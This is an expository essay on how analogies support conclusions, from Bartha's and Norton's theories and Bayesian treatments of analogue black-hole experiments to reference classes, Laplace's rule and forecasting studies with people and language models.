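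To apply the principles, we identify the critical factors, the features essential to the connection. As Bartha explains in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), the argument is good if the target is known to share at least one critical factor and is not known to lack any. The argument can still be good if we don't know whether the target has some of the critical factors, but a factor it is known to lack is a critical difference and defeats the argument.

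The method is easiest to see in mathematics, where the prior association is a proof. In the earlier example of the square and the cube, the proof starts with a rectangle whose sides are x and y. If the perimeter is fixed, x + y equals a constant c, so the area is x(c − x). This is largest when x is c/2, which makes the sides equal. The proof uses a formula for the area, a fixed perimeter and a theorem about finding maximum values. For boxes, the counterparts are a formula for the volume, a fixed surface area and a similar theorem for functions of two variables. Nothing the proof depends on is known to be missing, so it is worth trying to prove that the cube has the largest volume.

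Unlike Hesse, Bartha accepts correlations as prior associations, so Franklin's argument passes. Schaumann's argument also passes. In animals given morphine, a curved tail accompanies pain relief. Meperidine also curves the tail, and in 1934 nobody knew of anything it lacked that morphine needs to relieve pain, so pain relief was a serious possibility. Bartha's model also gives the right result for the Antarctic lakes, because the microbes there don't depend on the cold, and a warmer Mars does not lack anything they need.

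Schaumann's table could have supported a warning too. Morphine is addictive, and the argument that meperidine might also be addictive passes the same test as the argument about pain. Some doctors in the 1940s thought meperidine was less habit-forming than morphine, but it soon proved addictive, and the United States brought it under the federal narcotics laws.

Bartha uses an example about buying a used car to argue that a single shared critical factor can be enough to make something a serious possibility. Easwaran doubted this for much of Bartha's book, until he reached that argument. Suppose a buyer is still considering a car that she knows to be a red 2006 Toyota Prius, and she finds another that she knows only to be a red Toyota. It would be unreasonable for her to reject the second car at this stage, since for all she knows it is just as good as the first. She would have grounds to reject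 it if she learned that it lacked something she wanted.

Bartha's justification of analogies has a similar form. Suppose Schaumann knew only that morphine curves a mouse's tail, which is all he knew about meperidine. He might later learn things that would make him take seriously the idea that morphine relieves pain, so he should not dismiss it yet. Bartha calls this step Reflection. The next step, Symmetry, is that problems that are the same in every respect we know to matter should be treated the same way. What Schaumann actually knew about meperidine matches what he knew about morphine in the imagined case, so he should not dismiss the idea that meperidine relieves pain either.

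Bartha concedes that the justification may prove too much, because the model may be too vague or too permissive. The justification cannot show that a conclusion is likely. Suppose pharmacologists had also known of a drug that curves the tail and has no effect on pain. The same two steps would then make it a serious possibility that meperidine does not relieve pain. Both possibilities can be serious at once and can justify the same experiment, but credences in them must add up to 1, so the credence in one fixes the credence in the other.

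Bartha also ranks the arguments that pass. An argument is stronger if the prior association is strong, if the positive analogy is extensive, or if several analogies support the same conclusion. But these rankings are qualitative, and he leaves part of the evaluation to good judgment.

### Norton's material theory

John Norton regards that reliance on judgment as a symptom of the lack of any general rule for analogy. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that this lack is also why philosophers keep adding conditions to the rules they propose. In his view, a particular fact that covers both systems justifies each analogical inference. This fact, which he calls the fact of analogy, is a kind of linking generalisation.

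Galileo's argument that the Moon has mountains illustrates this. He saw points of light in the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew until they joined the bright part, as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sun before the plains below. The fact of analogy is that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. The bright points therefore have to be high ground, and Galileo could use triangles to calculate that the highest stood about four miles above the surface. The Earth was only a convenient example of an uneven body in sunlight. He could have compared the Moon to a face turning towards a lamp, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

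On Norton's view, we find out how good an analogy is by investigating the fact behind it. Engineers do this with the Reynolds analogy, which relates the friction between a moving fluid and the wall of a pipe to the heat that passes between them. Friction is much easier to measure, so engineers would like to calculate heat transfer from it. The analogy holds if f/8 = St, where f is a measure of friction and St a measure of heat transfer. Measurements showed that the equation is a rough approximation for gases in turbulent flow, and that it fails for turbulent liquids and for any fluid in smooth flow. Engineers can use these results to decide when to rely on the analogy, which they could not have done by counting the ways heat resembles momentum.

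The linking fact for meperidine and morphine is that both act on opioid receptors, molecules on nerve cells that researchers identified only in the 1970s. Schaumann could have conjectured in 1934 that meperidine acts on the nervous system in the same way as morphine, and Norton allows a fact of analogy to be a conjecture. But Schaumann's main reason would have been the curved tail. Galileo also had to conjecture that the dark patches were shadows, but he already knew how shadows form and move. Nobody then had comparable knowledge of how morphine works.

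Bartha builds his reply to Norton on cases like this. He agrees that nearly every successful analogy turns out to rest on a linking fact, but points out that people often discover the fact only at the end of an inquiry that the analogy started. Until then, advice to find the fact and check it doesn't help them decide whether the analogy is worth pursuing. One of his examples is the nineteenth-century idea that atoms emit light much as a tuning fork emits sound. Physicists who took the idea seriously looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of light from hydrogen. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, and atoms turned out not to. Bartha thinks the analogy was still reasonable to pursue until the measurements went against it, but on Norton's theory it had no justification.

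Norton could answer that a merely possible linking fact supports a merely possible conclusion, since he says that doubts about the fact carry over to the inference. That answer would permit Schaumann's conjecture, but also many worse ones, because almost any two things might have some unknown fact in common. Norton would need something like Bartha's critical factors to pick out the conjectures worth testing. Bartha, in turn, cannot get from a serious possibility to a forecast without the kind of knowledge that Norton asks for.

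Schaumann's research also relied on a second analogy, from animals to people. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, treats animal tests of medicines as predictive analogies, which he thinks can be far more reliable than analogies that merely suggest a new theory. On his account, a predictive analogy holds if the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant, meaning that they don't affect the predicted outcome in the circumstances at hand. Mice differ from people in countless ways, but most of these differences may not affect whether a drug dulls pain. Once pharmacologists have good evidence of this, they can predict what the drug will do in people. In 1934 they lacked that evidence for meperidine, so they had to give it to people to learn its effects.

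The table gives each account's verdict on Schaumann's argument and the kind of conclusion that an analogy can support if it satisfies the account.

| Account | Schaumann's argument in 1934 | Kind of conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook guidelines | Unclear, since the count is arbitrary | A degree of probability, with no agreed figure |
| Hesse's conditions | Passes if a common cause is enough | Serious possibility |
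| Gentner's structure mapping | Weak | A degree of plausibility, with no link to credence |
| Davies and Russell's determination rules | Valid, but the rule lacked support | Certainty if the rule is certain, otherwise a probability that depends on the rule |
| Bartha's articulation model | Passes | Serious possibility |
| Norton's material theory | Rests on an unsupported conjecture | Whatever the linking fact supports, from possibility to certainty |

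## Can the strength of an analogy be measured?

Mill thought we could express the strength of an analogy as a probability by comparing the known points of agreement with the known points of difference. If two things agree in nine of the ten properties we have compared, his rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the second also has any further property of the first. His only restriction was that we must already know a good deal about both, so the rule suits a botanist studying a newly discovered plant but not Reid's argument about the planets.

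The economist Roy Harrod gave the rule a mathematical basis in 1956. The properties of the source are like balls in an urn, white if the target shares the property and black if it does not. Learning whether the target shares a property is like drawing a ball at random. If only half the balls were white, ten draws would produce nine or more white ones only about once in a hundred tries. Someone who draws nine white balls out of ten can therefore conclude that most of the balls are white, and that the next one, which stands for the property she is interested in, is probably white too.

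Bartha raises two objections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first, which also arose with morphine and meperidine, is that the result depends on what we count as one property. In the table for Earth and Mars, the settled rows contained three similarities and one difference, which gives 0.75. If we replace the lengths of the two years with "has a year shorter than 1,000 days", the difference becomes a fourth similarity and the figure rises to 1. If we keep the original rows and add that Mars is smaller, redder, farther from the Sun and slower in its orbit, the figure falls to 0.375, although all these descriptions are true. The second objection is that the rule assigns the same figure to every remaining feature. On the original count, the probability is 0.75 that Mars has oceans, 0.75 that it has life and 0.75 that it has both, which makes sense only if it cannot have one without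 the other.

*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn, 2021) draws on a more general argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine against measuring similarity by counting shared properties. Suppose that any collection of objects defines a property, that of belonging to it. In a world that contains only an apple, a pear and a tennis ball, the apple and the pear share two properties, because they both belong to the collection of just those two and to the collection of all three. The apple and the tennis ball also share two, for the same reason. However many objects there are, every pair shares the same number of properties. To get different counts, we would have to admit only collections of similar things, which would make the definition of similarity circular.

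Bartha's other objection is that the known properties are not a random sample. People who argue from an analogy look for similarities, and their critics look for differences. Even an impartial observer's sample is biased, because it is limited by what can be observed. In 1785, for example, most of what astronomers knew about Mars was what a telescope could show. New hazards add a further bias, because the source often comes to mind precisely because it resembles the target, which is like drawing from many urns and reporting only the one that gave the most white balls.

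A more cautious rule would drop the proportion and count each similarity as adding some support. Achinstein's comparison of swans and line segments is a counterexample to that rule too. Mill's rule would score the comparison at 1, because the two cases match in every logical property Achinstein compared. Bartha judges that nobody has ever produced an acceptable rule for analogical inference, or even a plausible candidate.

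### Probability from logic

Keynes tried to justify analogy by assuming that variety in the universe is limited, so that any object's qualities fall into a finite number of independent groups. If the source and the target share some qualities, there is a chance that these belong to a group that also contains the quality we want to infer. With this principle and some further assumptions, Keynes proved that similarities raise the probability of the conclusion when there are no known differences.

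Hesse found that the theorem fails when there is any substantial known difference between the source and the target. The similarities then don't change the probability. Since real sources and targets nearly always differ in some known way, the theorem hardly ever applies. It fails because Keynes's method of assigning probabilities doesn't allow for learning from experience. Similarly, someone who is certain that a coin is fair will still give heads a probability of one half on the next toss, even after a hundred heads in a row.

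In 1974 Hesse proposed building a bias towards generalisation into the prior probabilities. Bartha objects that this assumption concerns only the form of statements, so it cannot distinguish a good analogy from a worthless one.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap and his followers developed rules that do allow learning. In a typical one, the probability that the next individual is of kind k is

(nₖ + λγₖ) / (n + λ)

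where n is the number of individuals observed so far, nₖ is how many of them were of kind k, γₖ is the probability of kind k before any observation, and λ sets how slowly observations change it. Suppose γₖ is one half and we have seen a single individual, which was of kind k. If λ is 2, the probability that the next one is of kind k is 0.67, and if λ is 18, it is 0.53. Logic does not tell us which value of λ to use. Later versions let an observation of one kind raise the probability of similar kinds too, but someone then has to specify how similar the kinds are. Bartha notes that most of this work is not about arguments like Franklin's or Schaumann's, and he finds it unclear whether it could supply a general rule for them.

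### A calculation about black holes

The most detailed recent attempt to calculate what an analogy contributes comes from a dispute about black holes. In the 1970s Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes emit faint heat radiation. For any black hole that astronomers can detect, this radiation would be millions of times colder than the background radiation that fills space, so physicists have little hope of measuring it. In 1981 William Unruh pointed out that a fluid flowing faster than sound traps sound much as a black hole traps light, and that the equations for the two have the same form. Physicists can build these fluid systems, called "dumb holes". *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (Nappo and Cangiotti, 2022) describes several experiments, including one in which Jeff Steinhauer reported the sound version of Hawking's radiation in an ultracold gas in 2016.

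Hawking's calculation has the well-known weakness that it traces the radiation back to wavelengths so short that the theories he used probably fail there. The calculation for fluids has a similar weakness, because it reaches wavelengths shorter than the distance between atoms. If the radiation appears in a fluid anyway, the weakness doesn't make the prediction wrong for fluids, and physicists would like to know whether they can infer anything about black holes from this.

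Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, answer with a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which an arrow from one claim to another means that the first bears directly on the probability of the second. Their network has four claims:

- **X:** very short wavelengths make no significant difference to the radiation, so fluids and black holes share the physics that matters.
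- **M:** Hawking's model is adequate for black holes, the target.
- **A:** the corresponding model is adequate for the fluid, the source.
- **E:** the experiment on the fluid detects the radiation.

Arrows run from X to M, from X to A, and from A to E, so E can affect M only through X. Dardashti and colleagues prove that E raises the probability of M if X is neither certainly true nor certainly false, M and A are each more probable when X is true than when it is false, and E is more probable when A is true than when it is false. E is new evidence, unlike Reid's list of resemblances, so Easwaran's objection about already known facts does not apply.

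To illustrate the size of the effect, let Pr(X) be 0.5. Let A have a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false, and let E have a probability of 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose first that M also has a probability of 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false, which makes its starting probability 0.5.

1. If X is true, the probability of E is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If X is false, it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.
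2. By Bayes's theorem, observing E raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.82.
3. The probability of M is now 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.76.

Now suppose that M depends on X only slightly, with a probability of 0.52 if X is true and 0.48 if it is false. The first two steps stay the same, but the third gives 0.82 × 0.52 + 0.18 × 0.48, or about 0.51. The general formula is

rise in M = rise in X × (Pr(M given X) − Pr(M given not-X))

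The experiment affects only the rise in X. The factor in brackets describes how black holes depend on X, which no experiment on a fluid measures. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the change, but its size depends on a link that we have to assume.

More experiments do not remove this dependence. In *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016), Thébault, one of Dardashti's co-authors, expected that finding the effect in a range of materials could strengthen the support very quickly. But Dardashti and colleagues also prove that the support has a limit. At best, the experiments make us certain of X, and the probability of M is then whatever we assumed it would be if X were true. The table extends the example to further experiments, each using a different material and the same probabilities.

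| Assumed probability of M | At the start | After one experiment | After three | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 if X, 0.1 if not | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.52 if X, 0.48 if not | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The starting probability of X matters too. Dardashti and colleagues put it above one half, because Unruh and Ralf Schützhold had shown in 2005 that short wavelengths make hardly any difference under certain conditions. Nappo and Cangiotti reply that nobody knows whether black holes meet those conditions, and that Unruh and Schützhold themselves described exceptions that did not look artificial. If we give X a starting probability of 0.01 and keep the strong link, a successful experiment raises the probability of M only from about 0.11 to about 0.14.

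The direction of support alone tells us very little, because the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019), in *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, point out that everything has the Big Bang as a common cause. If the faintest link is enough, evidence about almost anything supports claims about almost anything else. A toxicologist who hears that a study of one fibre "supports" a claim about another learns almost nothing unless she also knows how strong the link is.

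### Can the experiment support the link?

In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, Bartha questions whether the network avoids a strong assumption, and gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, then puts another coin in each of two boxes. Both are biased towards heads if the toss landed heads, and towards tails if it landed tails. She then takes one box away. We open the other, toss the coin inside and get heads. All the conditions of the theorem hold, and the result is evidence that the missing coin is also biased towards heads, but only because the same toss determined the bias of both coins.

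Suppose she had instead tossed a fair coin separately for each box. The coin in front of us would look and land the same way, but it would tell us nothing about the other one. Tossing it a thousand times would not reveal which procedure she had followed. In the black-hole case, the arrow from X to M corresponds to her procedure, and physicists have to justify it on grounds other than the behavior of fluids.

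Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, go further and call the reasoning circular. Physicists want to find out whether Hawking's model applies to real black holes, and the three argue that anyone who draws the arrow from X to M has already assumed that it probably does. They find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make us ever more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole". They compare this to a dispute about consciousness. A functionalist gives a probability of 0.75 to the claim that any system organised in a certain way is conscious, and a dualist gives it 0.01. If they put the claim into such a network and then observe thousands of people, both should become more confident that a whole population organised in that way is itself conscious. The dualist will protest that studying individual people does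 not address the question.

The charge of circularity seems too strong. A physicist can have reasons for the arrow from outside the fluid experiments, such as the success of quantum theory and relativity elsewhere, and she can draw it without assuming that M is true. Nappo and Cangiotti think that dumb holes give limited but real evidence about black holes, as tests on mice do about people. But Crowther and colleagues are right that the experiments cannot strengthen the link they rely on. According to a later reply summarised in the *Annotated bibliography* (2023) of the philosophy of astrophysics, such experiments can bear on black holes only if we know that the small-scale physics of the two systems is relevantly similar, or can observe the large-scale behaviour of black holes themselves.

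People who assess a new drug or fibre are usually better placed, since they can examine the target. Even so, a figure that depends on an assumed link may deserve less trust than one that does not. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter give the example of a patient, Jones, who can choose between two treatments for a virus. The first cured 80 per cent of the people who took it. The second cured 95 per cent of rats, and doctors who allow for the differences between rats and people calculate that it should cure 80 per cent of people. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter guess that almost every patient would choose the first treatment, and they suggest that we sometimes hesitate to count results from one system as evidence about another. A simpler explanation is that Jones doubts the second figure because an error in the assumed link between rats and people would change it.

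### When a known law supplies the numbers

Some analogies yield precise and reliable figures. Shipbuilders had long used small models to design full-size ships, but their predictions were poor until the English engineer William Froude worked out, in the nineteenth century, how fast a model has to move. Its speed has to give it the same value as the ship of what engineers now call the Froude number:

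F = v / √(gl)

Here v is the speed, l is the length of the hull and g is the acceleration due to gravity. When the two numbers are equal, the resistance from waves and eddies is proportional to the cube of the length.

Suppose engineers want to know the resistance of a 100-metre ship at 10 metres per second, and they have a 4-metre model of it. The ship is 25 times as long, so they have to tow the model at 10/√25, or 2 metres per second. If waves and eddies then hold the model back with a force of 10 newtons, the force on the ship will be 10 × 25³, or about 156,000 newtons. (Friction between the hull and the water follows a different rule, so they calculate it separately.)

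A model ship differs from the real ship in many ways, such as having no engine or crew and weighing far less, but these differences don't matter because the engineers know which quantities determine the resistance. Froude's law is a linking generalisation, like the facts that Norton looks for behind every analogy, and unlike the link between X and M, it rests on measurements of both models and ships. Edgar Buckingham showed in 1914 that engineers can often make such predictions without knowing all the underlying physics. They need to know which ratios, such as the Froude number, determine the result, and to make those ratios equal in the model and the real thing.

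The precision comes from the law, so it applies only to what the law covers. The towing test doesn't measure how likely the ship is to hit an iceberg, however closely the model resembles the ship.

### Three grades of support

Bartha distinguishes three grades of support that an analogy can give to a hypothesis H. In *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation*, he expresses them in terms of probability, where E is a new observation of the source:

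- **Plausibility:** the prior probability of H is not negligible.
- **Incremental confirmation:** H is more probable given E than it was before.
- **Strong confirmation:** given E, the probability of H is above some chosen threshold.

Ship models give strong confirmation, because engineers know the linking generalisation in advance. At the other end of the scale, an analogy may give only a reason to think that such a generalisation could exist. The archaeologist who compared the marks on Moche pots with those of modern Peruvian potters offered the comparison only as a possible explanation to test when more data became available, even though the people living there today descend from the Moche.

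Research on spinal muscular atrophy, in which the nerve cells that control muscles gradually die, belongs in between. People get the disease when the gene SMN1 fails. They also have up to four copies of a backup gene, SMN2, and the more of it that works, the more slowly the cells die. Mice have no backup gene, so they die before birth if both copies of their single gene fail, and no naturally born mouse has the disease. Researchers therefore delete one copy of the mouse gene and alter the other to resemble human SMN2. These mice survive and develop the disease, and work on them has helped to produce treatments for people.

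Mice and people share most of their genes, but this broad generalisation by itself supports only the plausibility of a hypothesis about a human disease. The researchers narrowed it by building the relevant similarity into the mice, and Bartha thinks their results arguably count as incremental confirmation of the hypothesis.

Incremental confirmation is a change in probability, while the other two grades concern its level, so the three do not form a single scale. A study that raises the probability of a harm from one in a million to two in a million gives incremental confirmation but not strong confirmation. Conversely, if engineers are already nearly certain how a ship will behave, another towing test can add almost nothing, even though the probability is above the threshold for strong confirmation. Anyone who reports that an analogy "provides evidence" of a danger should therefore say how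 probable the danger was beforehand.

### Can possibility itself have degrees?

Even if an analogy cannot supply a probability, it might still show how possible a harm is. The laws of nature either allow the harm or don't, but our knowledge can count against it to different degrees. The English economist G. L. S. Shackle built a theory of decisions on this idea. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in their *Introduction* to a set of papers on severe uncertainty, describe it as an alternative to probability for cases where the usual rule for adding probabilities fails.

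Shackle defined the potential surprise of an event as how surprised a person would be if it happened. It is zero if she sees no obstacle to the event and highest if she thinks the event is impossible. Unlike probabilities, degrees of surprise do not have to add up to a fixed total. Someone who knows nothing about how the food dye affects hearing can assign zero surprise both to the dye causing deafness and to it being harmless. With probabilities, she would have to divide a total of 1 between the two, and she might have no basis for doing so.

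Shackle's potential surprise measures what counts against an event, so an analogy can lower it by removing an obstacle. For example, the microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes make it less surprising that something could live on a cold planet. But an analogy with a known hazard usually gives a reason to expect an event, and this cannot lower its potential surprise if nothing counted against it, because the figure is already zero. Learning that the dye resembles a drug that damages hearing makes deafness a serious possibility, yet its potential surprise is still zero, the same as for the possibility that the dye improves hearing, which no evidence supports.

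A ranking of this kind is also harder than a probability to use in calculations or check against outcomes. In Shackle's theory, the degree of surprise attached to "A or B" is the smaller of the degrees attached to A and to B. Suppose a company sells 300 untested dyes, and a toxicologist would be mildly surprised if any particular one caused deafness. She would then be only mildly surprised if at least one of them did, just as if the company sold a single dye. If each dye had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing deafness, the chance that at least one did would be about 95 per cent. She also cannot multiply a degree of surprise by the number of people who might go deaf to work out whether a test is worth its cost. A forecaster who gives many different harms a 10 per cent chance can check later whether about a tenth of them occurred, but no particular share of cases would show that "mildly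 surprising" was the wrong description.

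## What can a set of precedents say about likelihood, and how well do forecasts from analogy do?

When we have several sources, we can count how many of them had the outcome we want to predict. These past cases form a reference class, and the share in which the outcome occurred is its base rate. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was in a small team working on a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team expected to need 18 to 30 months to prepare its proposal. Kahneman then asked one member, who had long experience of such work, to think of similar projects. He recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years to complete its proposal.

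Any one of those earlier projects would have shown that a curriculum can take seven years, and the whole set showed that this was normal. The man knew about them when he made his own estimate, but he had not thought of his team as belonging to the same class.

### What one precedent is worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate a probability from a short record. If s out of n past cases had the outcome, his rule of succession gives the next case a probability of

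(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For a single precedent in which the harm occurred, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 2/3 that the next case will be harmful. That is alarming for one case, but most of it comes from the prior. Laplace assumed that before we observe anything, every frequency of harm f between 0 and 1 is equally probable. This prior gives a probability of 1/2 before any observation, though hardly anyone thinks a new food dye is that likely to cause deafness. Observing one harmful case weights each frequency in proportion to f, so the probability density changes from 1 to 2f. The probability that the next case is harmful is the average of f under the new density, ∫ f × 2f df from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

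We can replace the uniform prior, which is Beta(1, 1), with another beta distribution. A person with the prior Beta(a, b) reasons as if she had already seen a + b cases, a of them harmful, so after n precedents, s of them harmful, her estimate is (s + a) / (n + a + b). Someone who starts with Beta(1, 99) expects 1 per cent of cases to be harmful, and one harmful precedent raises her estimate to 2/101, or about 0.02. She and Laplace both learn from the precedent that things of this kind can cause the harm, but they disagree about how often because they started with different priors.

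The shape of the prior matters as well as the starting estimate. Beta(0.01, 0.99) also has an average of 1 per cent, but it puts nearly all its weight on frequencies close to 0 or close to 1. It suits someone who thinks the members of the class all behave alike but doubts that they are harmful. One harmful case raises her estimate to about one half. Chemists reason this way when they melt one sample of a pure compound and expect every other sample to melt at the same temperature. Davies and Russell's determination rule is the extreme version of this belief, under which either everything with a feature has the property or nothing does.

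| Harmful cases in the record | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.01, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases yet | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 of 1 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 30 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 300 of 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

After a thousand cases the three people nearly agree, but nobody has a thousand precedents for a new kind of danger. The formula also assumes that the new case is comparable to the recorded ones. If it differs in a relevant way, more cases will make the estimate more precise but no more accurate, just as further experiments on fluids could not strengthen the assumed link to black holes.

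### Choosing the class

The food dye shares part of its molecule with certain drugs, so it belongs both to the class of food dyes and to the class of substances containing that part. Suppose that 2 of the 400 food dyes in use have damaged people's hearing, and that 4 of the 5 drugs with the shared part have done so. Laplace's rule puts the probability that the dye damages hearing at 0.7 per cent if we count dyes and 71 per cent if we count drugs, even though both records are correct.

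Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who named it, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice doesn't settle the choice here, because neither class is inside the other, and the only dye with the shared part is the one we are asking about. Narrowing a class generally makes its members more like the target but leaves fewer of them to count.

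The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem arises for people who use credences as well as for those who define probability as frequency. A theory of what a reasonable person should believe about the dye has to specify which of the dye's descriptions she should go by. A theory that allows any credences, provided they are consistent with one another, avoids the problem but gives her no guidance. Hájek concluded that probabilities are always relative to some description. Deafness has one probability given that something is a food dye and another given that it has the shared part, and neither is the dye's one true probability. An official deciding whether to permit the dye still has to choose one to act on.

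The assessor can make progress by asking what causes the damage. If the drugs harm hearing only at doses a thousand times greater than anyone gets from food, the class of drugs is a poor guide. If the shared part accumulates in the inner ear over the years, the class may be a good guide. Judging this requires knowing a linking generalisation, so an assessor who uses a base rate still has to answer the questions that arise with a single analogy. Disputes about advanced AI often have this form, with each side counting a different set of precedents.

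### Choosing the cases

Even within an agreed class, what precedents show about likelihood depends on how the cases were selected. Suppose a campaigner searches through 100 industrial fibres until she finds one that causes cancer. If each fibre has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, she is almost certain to find one. If each has a 1 per cent chance, she still has a 63 per cent chance of finding one. Her discovery is therefore only about 1.6 times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower. If she had picked one fibre at random and found it harmful, the ratio would have been 10. A manufacturer who searches for a harmless fibre will find one at either rate, so his precedent is even weaker evidence about the rate.

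People can search selectively for analogies without being dishonest. Green and Armstrong suspect that most forecasters look for an analogy that supports what they already expect, and stop when they find one. Their example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's approval of an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The officials relied only on the British port of Milford Haven, which they considered the most comparable site. Stewart and Leschine objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

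Green and Armstrong treat the spill as proof that the critics were right, but one spill is weak evidence of the annual risk, because even a port with a very low risk will have one sooner or later. The critics' objection was already sound in 1986, because we would expect a few years without a major spill at a fairly dangerous port as well as at a fairly safe one.

Survivors' records cannot include a catastrophe that kills everyone. In a simple example, half of a large number of inhabited planets face a 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe each century, and the other half face a 0.1 per cent chance. After twenty centuries, about 12 per cent of the dangerous planets and 98 per cent of the safer ones still have people on them. All the survivors have the same record of no catastrophes, so Laplace's rule gives them all a risk of 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, for the next century. Philosophers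 disagree about whether the survivors may count their survival as evidence. If they may, it favours the lower rate by about 8 to 1. If they may not, because they could not have observed anything else, their clean record is no evidence of which kind of planet they live on. Either way, they would learn more from smaller accidents, which people survive and record.

### Tests with people

Green and Armstrong tested whether analogies improve forecasts of how conflicts end. They wrote short accounts of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and disguised those that had already happened. They emailed the accounts to experts, who had to pick the outcome from a list of three to six. Some experts used only their judgement. Others had to describe as many similar conflicts as they could, rate each for similarity from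 0 to 10, and say which outcome on the list was closest to how each had ended. For each expert in this second group, Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the analogy rated most similar as the forecast, rather than the expert's own prediction.

| Forecasts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| … from experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
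| … from experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| … two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies produced more accurate forecasts than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. The gain was largest in the dam dispute, where 92 per cent of the forecasts from structured analogies were right, against 50 per cent for unaided judgement. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided judgement was right 73 per cent of the time and structured analogies 57 per cent. When experts made their own predictions after listing analogies, 42 per cent were correct. In 22 cases an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had just listed, and only a quarter of those predictions were right.

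The experiment has limits besides the small number of conflicts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They also classed 44 forecasts as unaided judgement even though the forecasters had tried, and failed, to think of analogies. These forecasts were about as accurate as the rest. Experts who could recall several analogies may also have been better forecasters for other reasons. Experience in managing conflicts does not seem to be one of them, since experts with more years of it did slightly worse.

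The result also supports base rates less than it first appears to. Even when an expert listed three analogies, the forecast used only the closest one. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies in four different ways, accuracy fell to 39 or 40 per cent. The experts had listed whatever analogies they happened to remember, not a systematic sample of past conflicts.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, compared the two approaches more directly. In a study of private-equity investments, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In another, on film revenues, a method that combines a reference class with reasoning from individual similar cases produced better forecasts than regression models. By contrast, the head of a major film studio says in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* that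 he usually forecasts a film's revenue from one earlier film and has never used more than two. The article also describes a private-equity team that expected a return of about 50 per cent on an investment, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The comparison gave the team a reason to doubt its forecast, though it did not show what the investment would earn.

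Thinking about the past also seems to help with smaller tasks. In a 1994 experiment that Green and Armstrong describe, 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who had first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic and twice as likely to finish on time. But in a study of sales promotions for two products, forecasts from past cases were no better than an expert buyer's.

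Evidence from forecasting tournaments supports the same conclusion, but less directly. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of forecasters' written reasons, in which the use of comparison classes was among the strongest correlates of accuracy. But comparison classes may not be why those forecasters were accurate. In a randomised trial, training people in ten principles improved their accuracy by 6 to 12 per cent, but using comparison classes was only one of the ten.

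### Tests with AI models

Researchers can isolate the effect of base rates more easily in AI models, because they can put the same question to a model with and without an instruction to use base rates. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four language models 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024, with 37 different instructions and a plain version for comparison. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227.

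| Instruction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.002 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only two of the 37 instructions had statistically significant effects, and both made the forecasts worse. These were the Bayesian instruction and Propose-Evaluate-Select, which raised the score by 0.033. A simpler analysis found a significant benefit from the two instructions about frequencies, but not from the ones about analogies or several classes. Schoenegger and colleagues also combined the frequency instructions with each other and with other successful ones, but no combination reliably improved the forecasts. The models all date from 2024 or earlier,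 and a newer model may look for a base rate without being asked.

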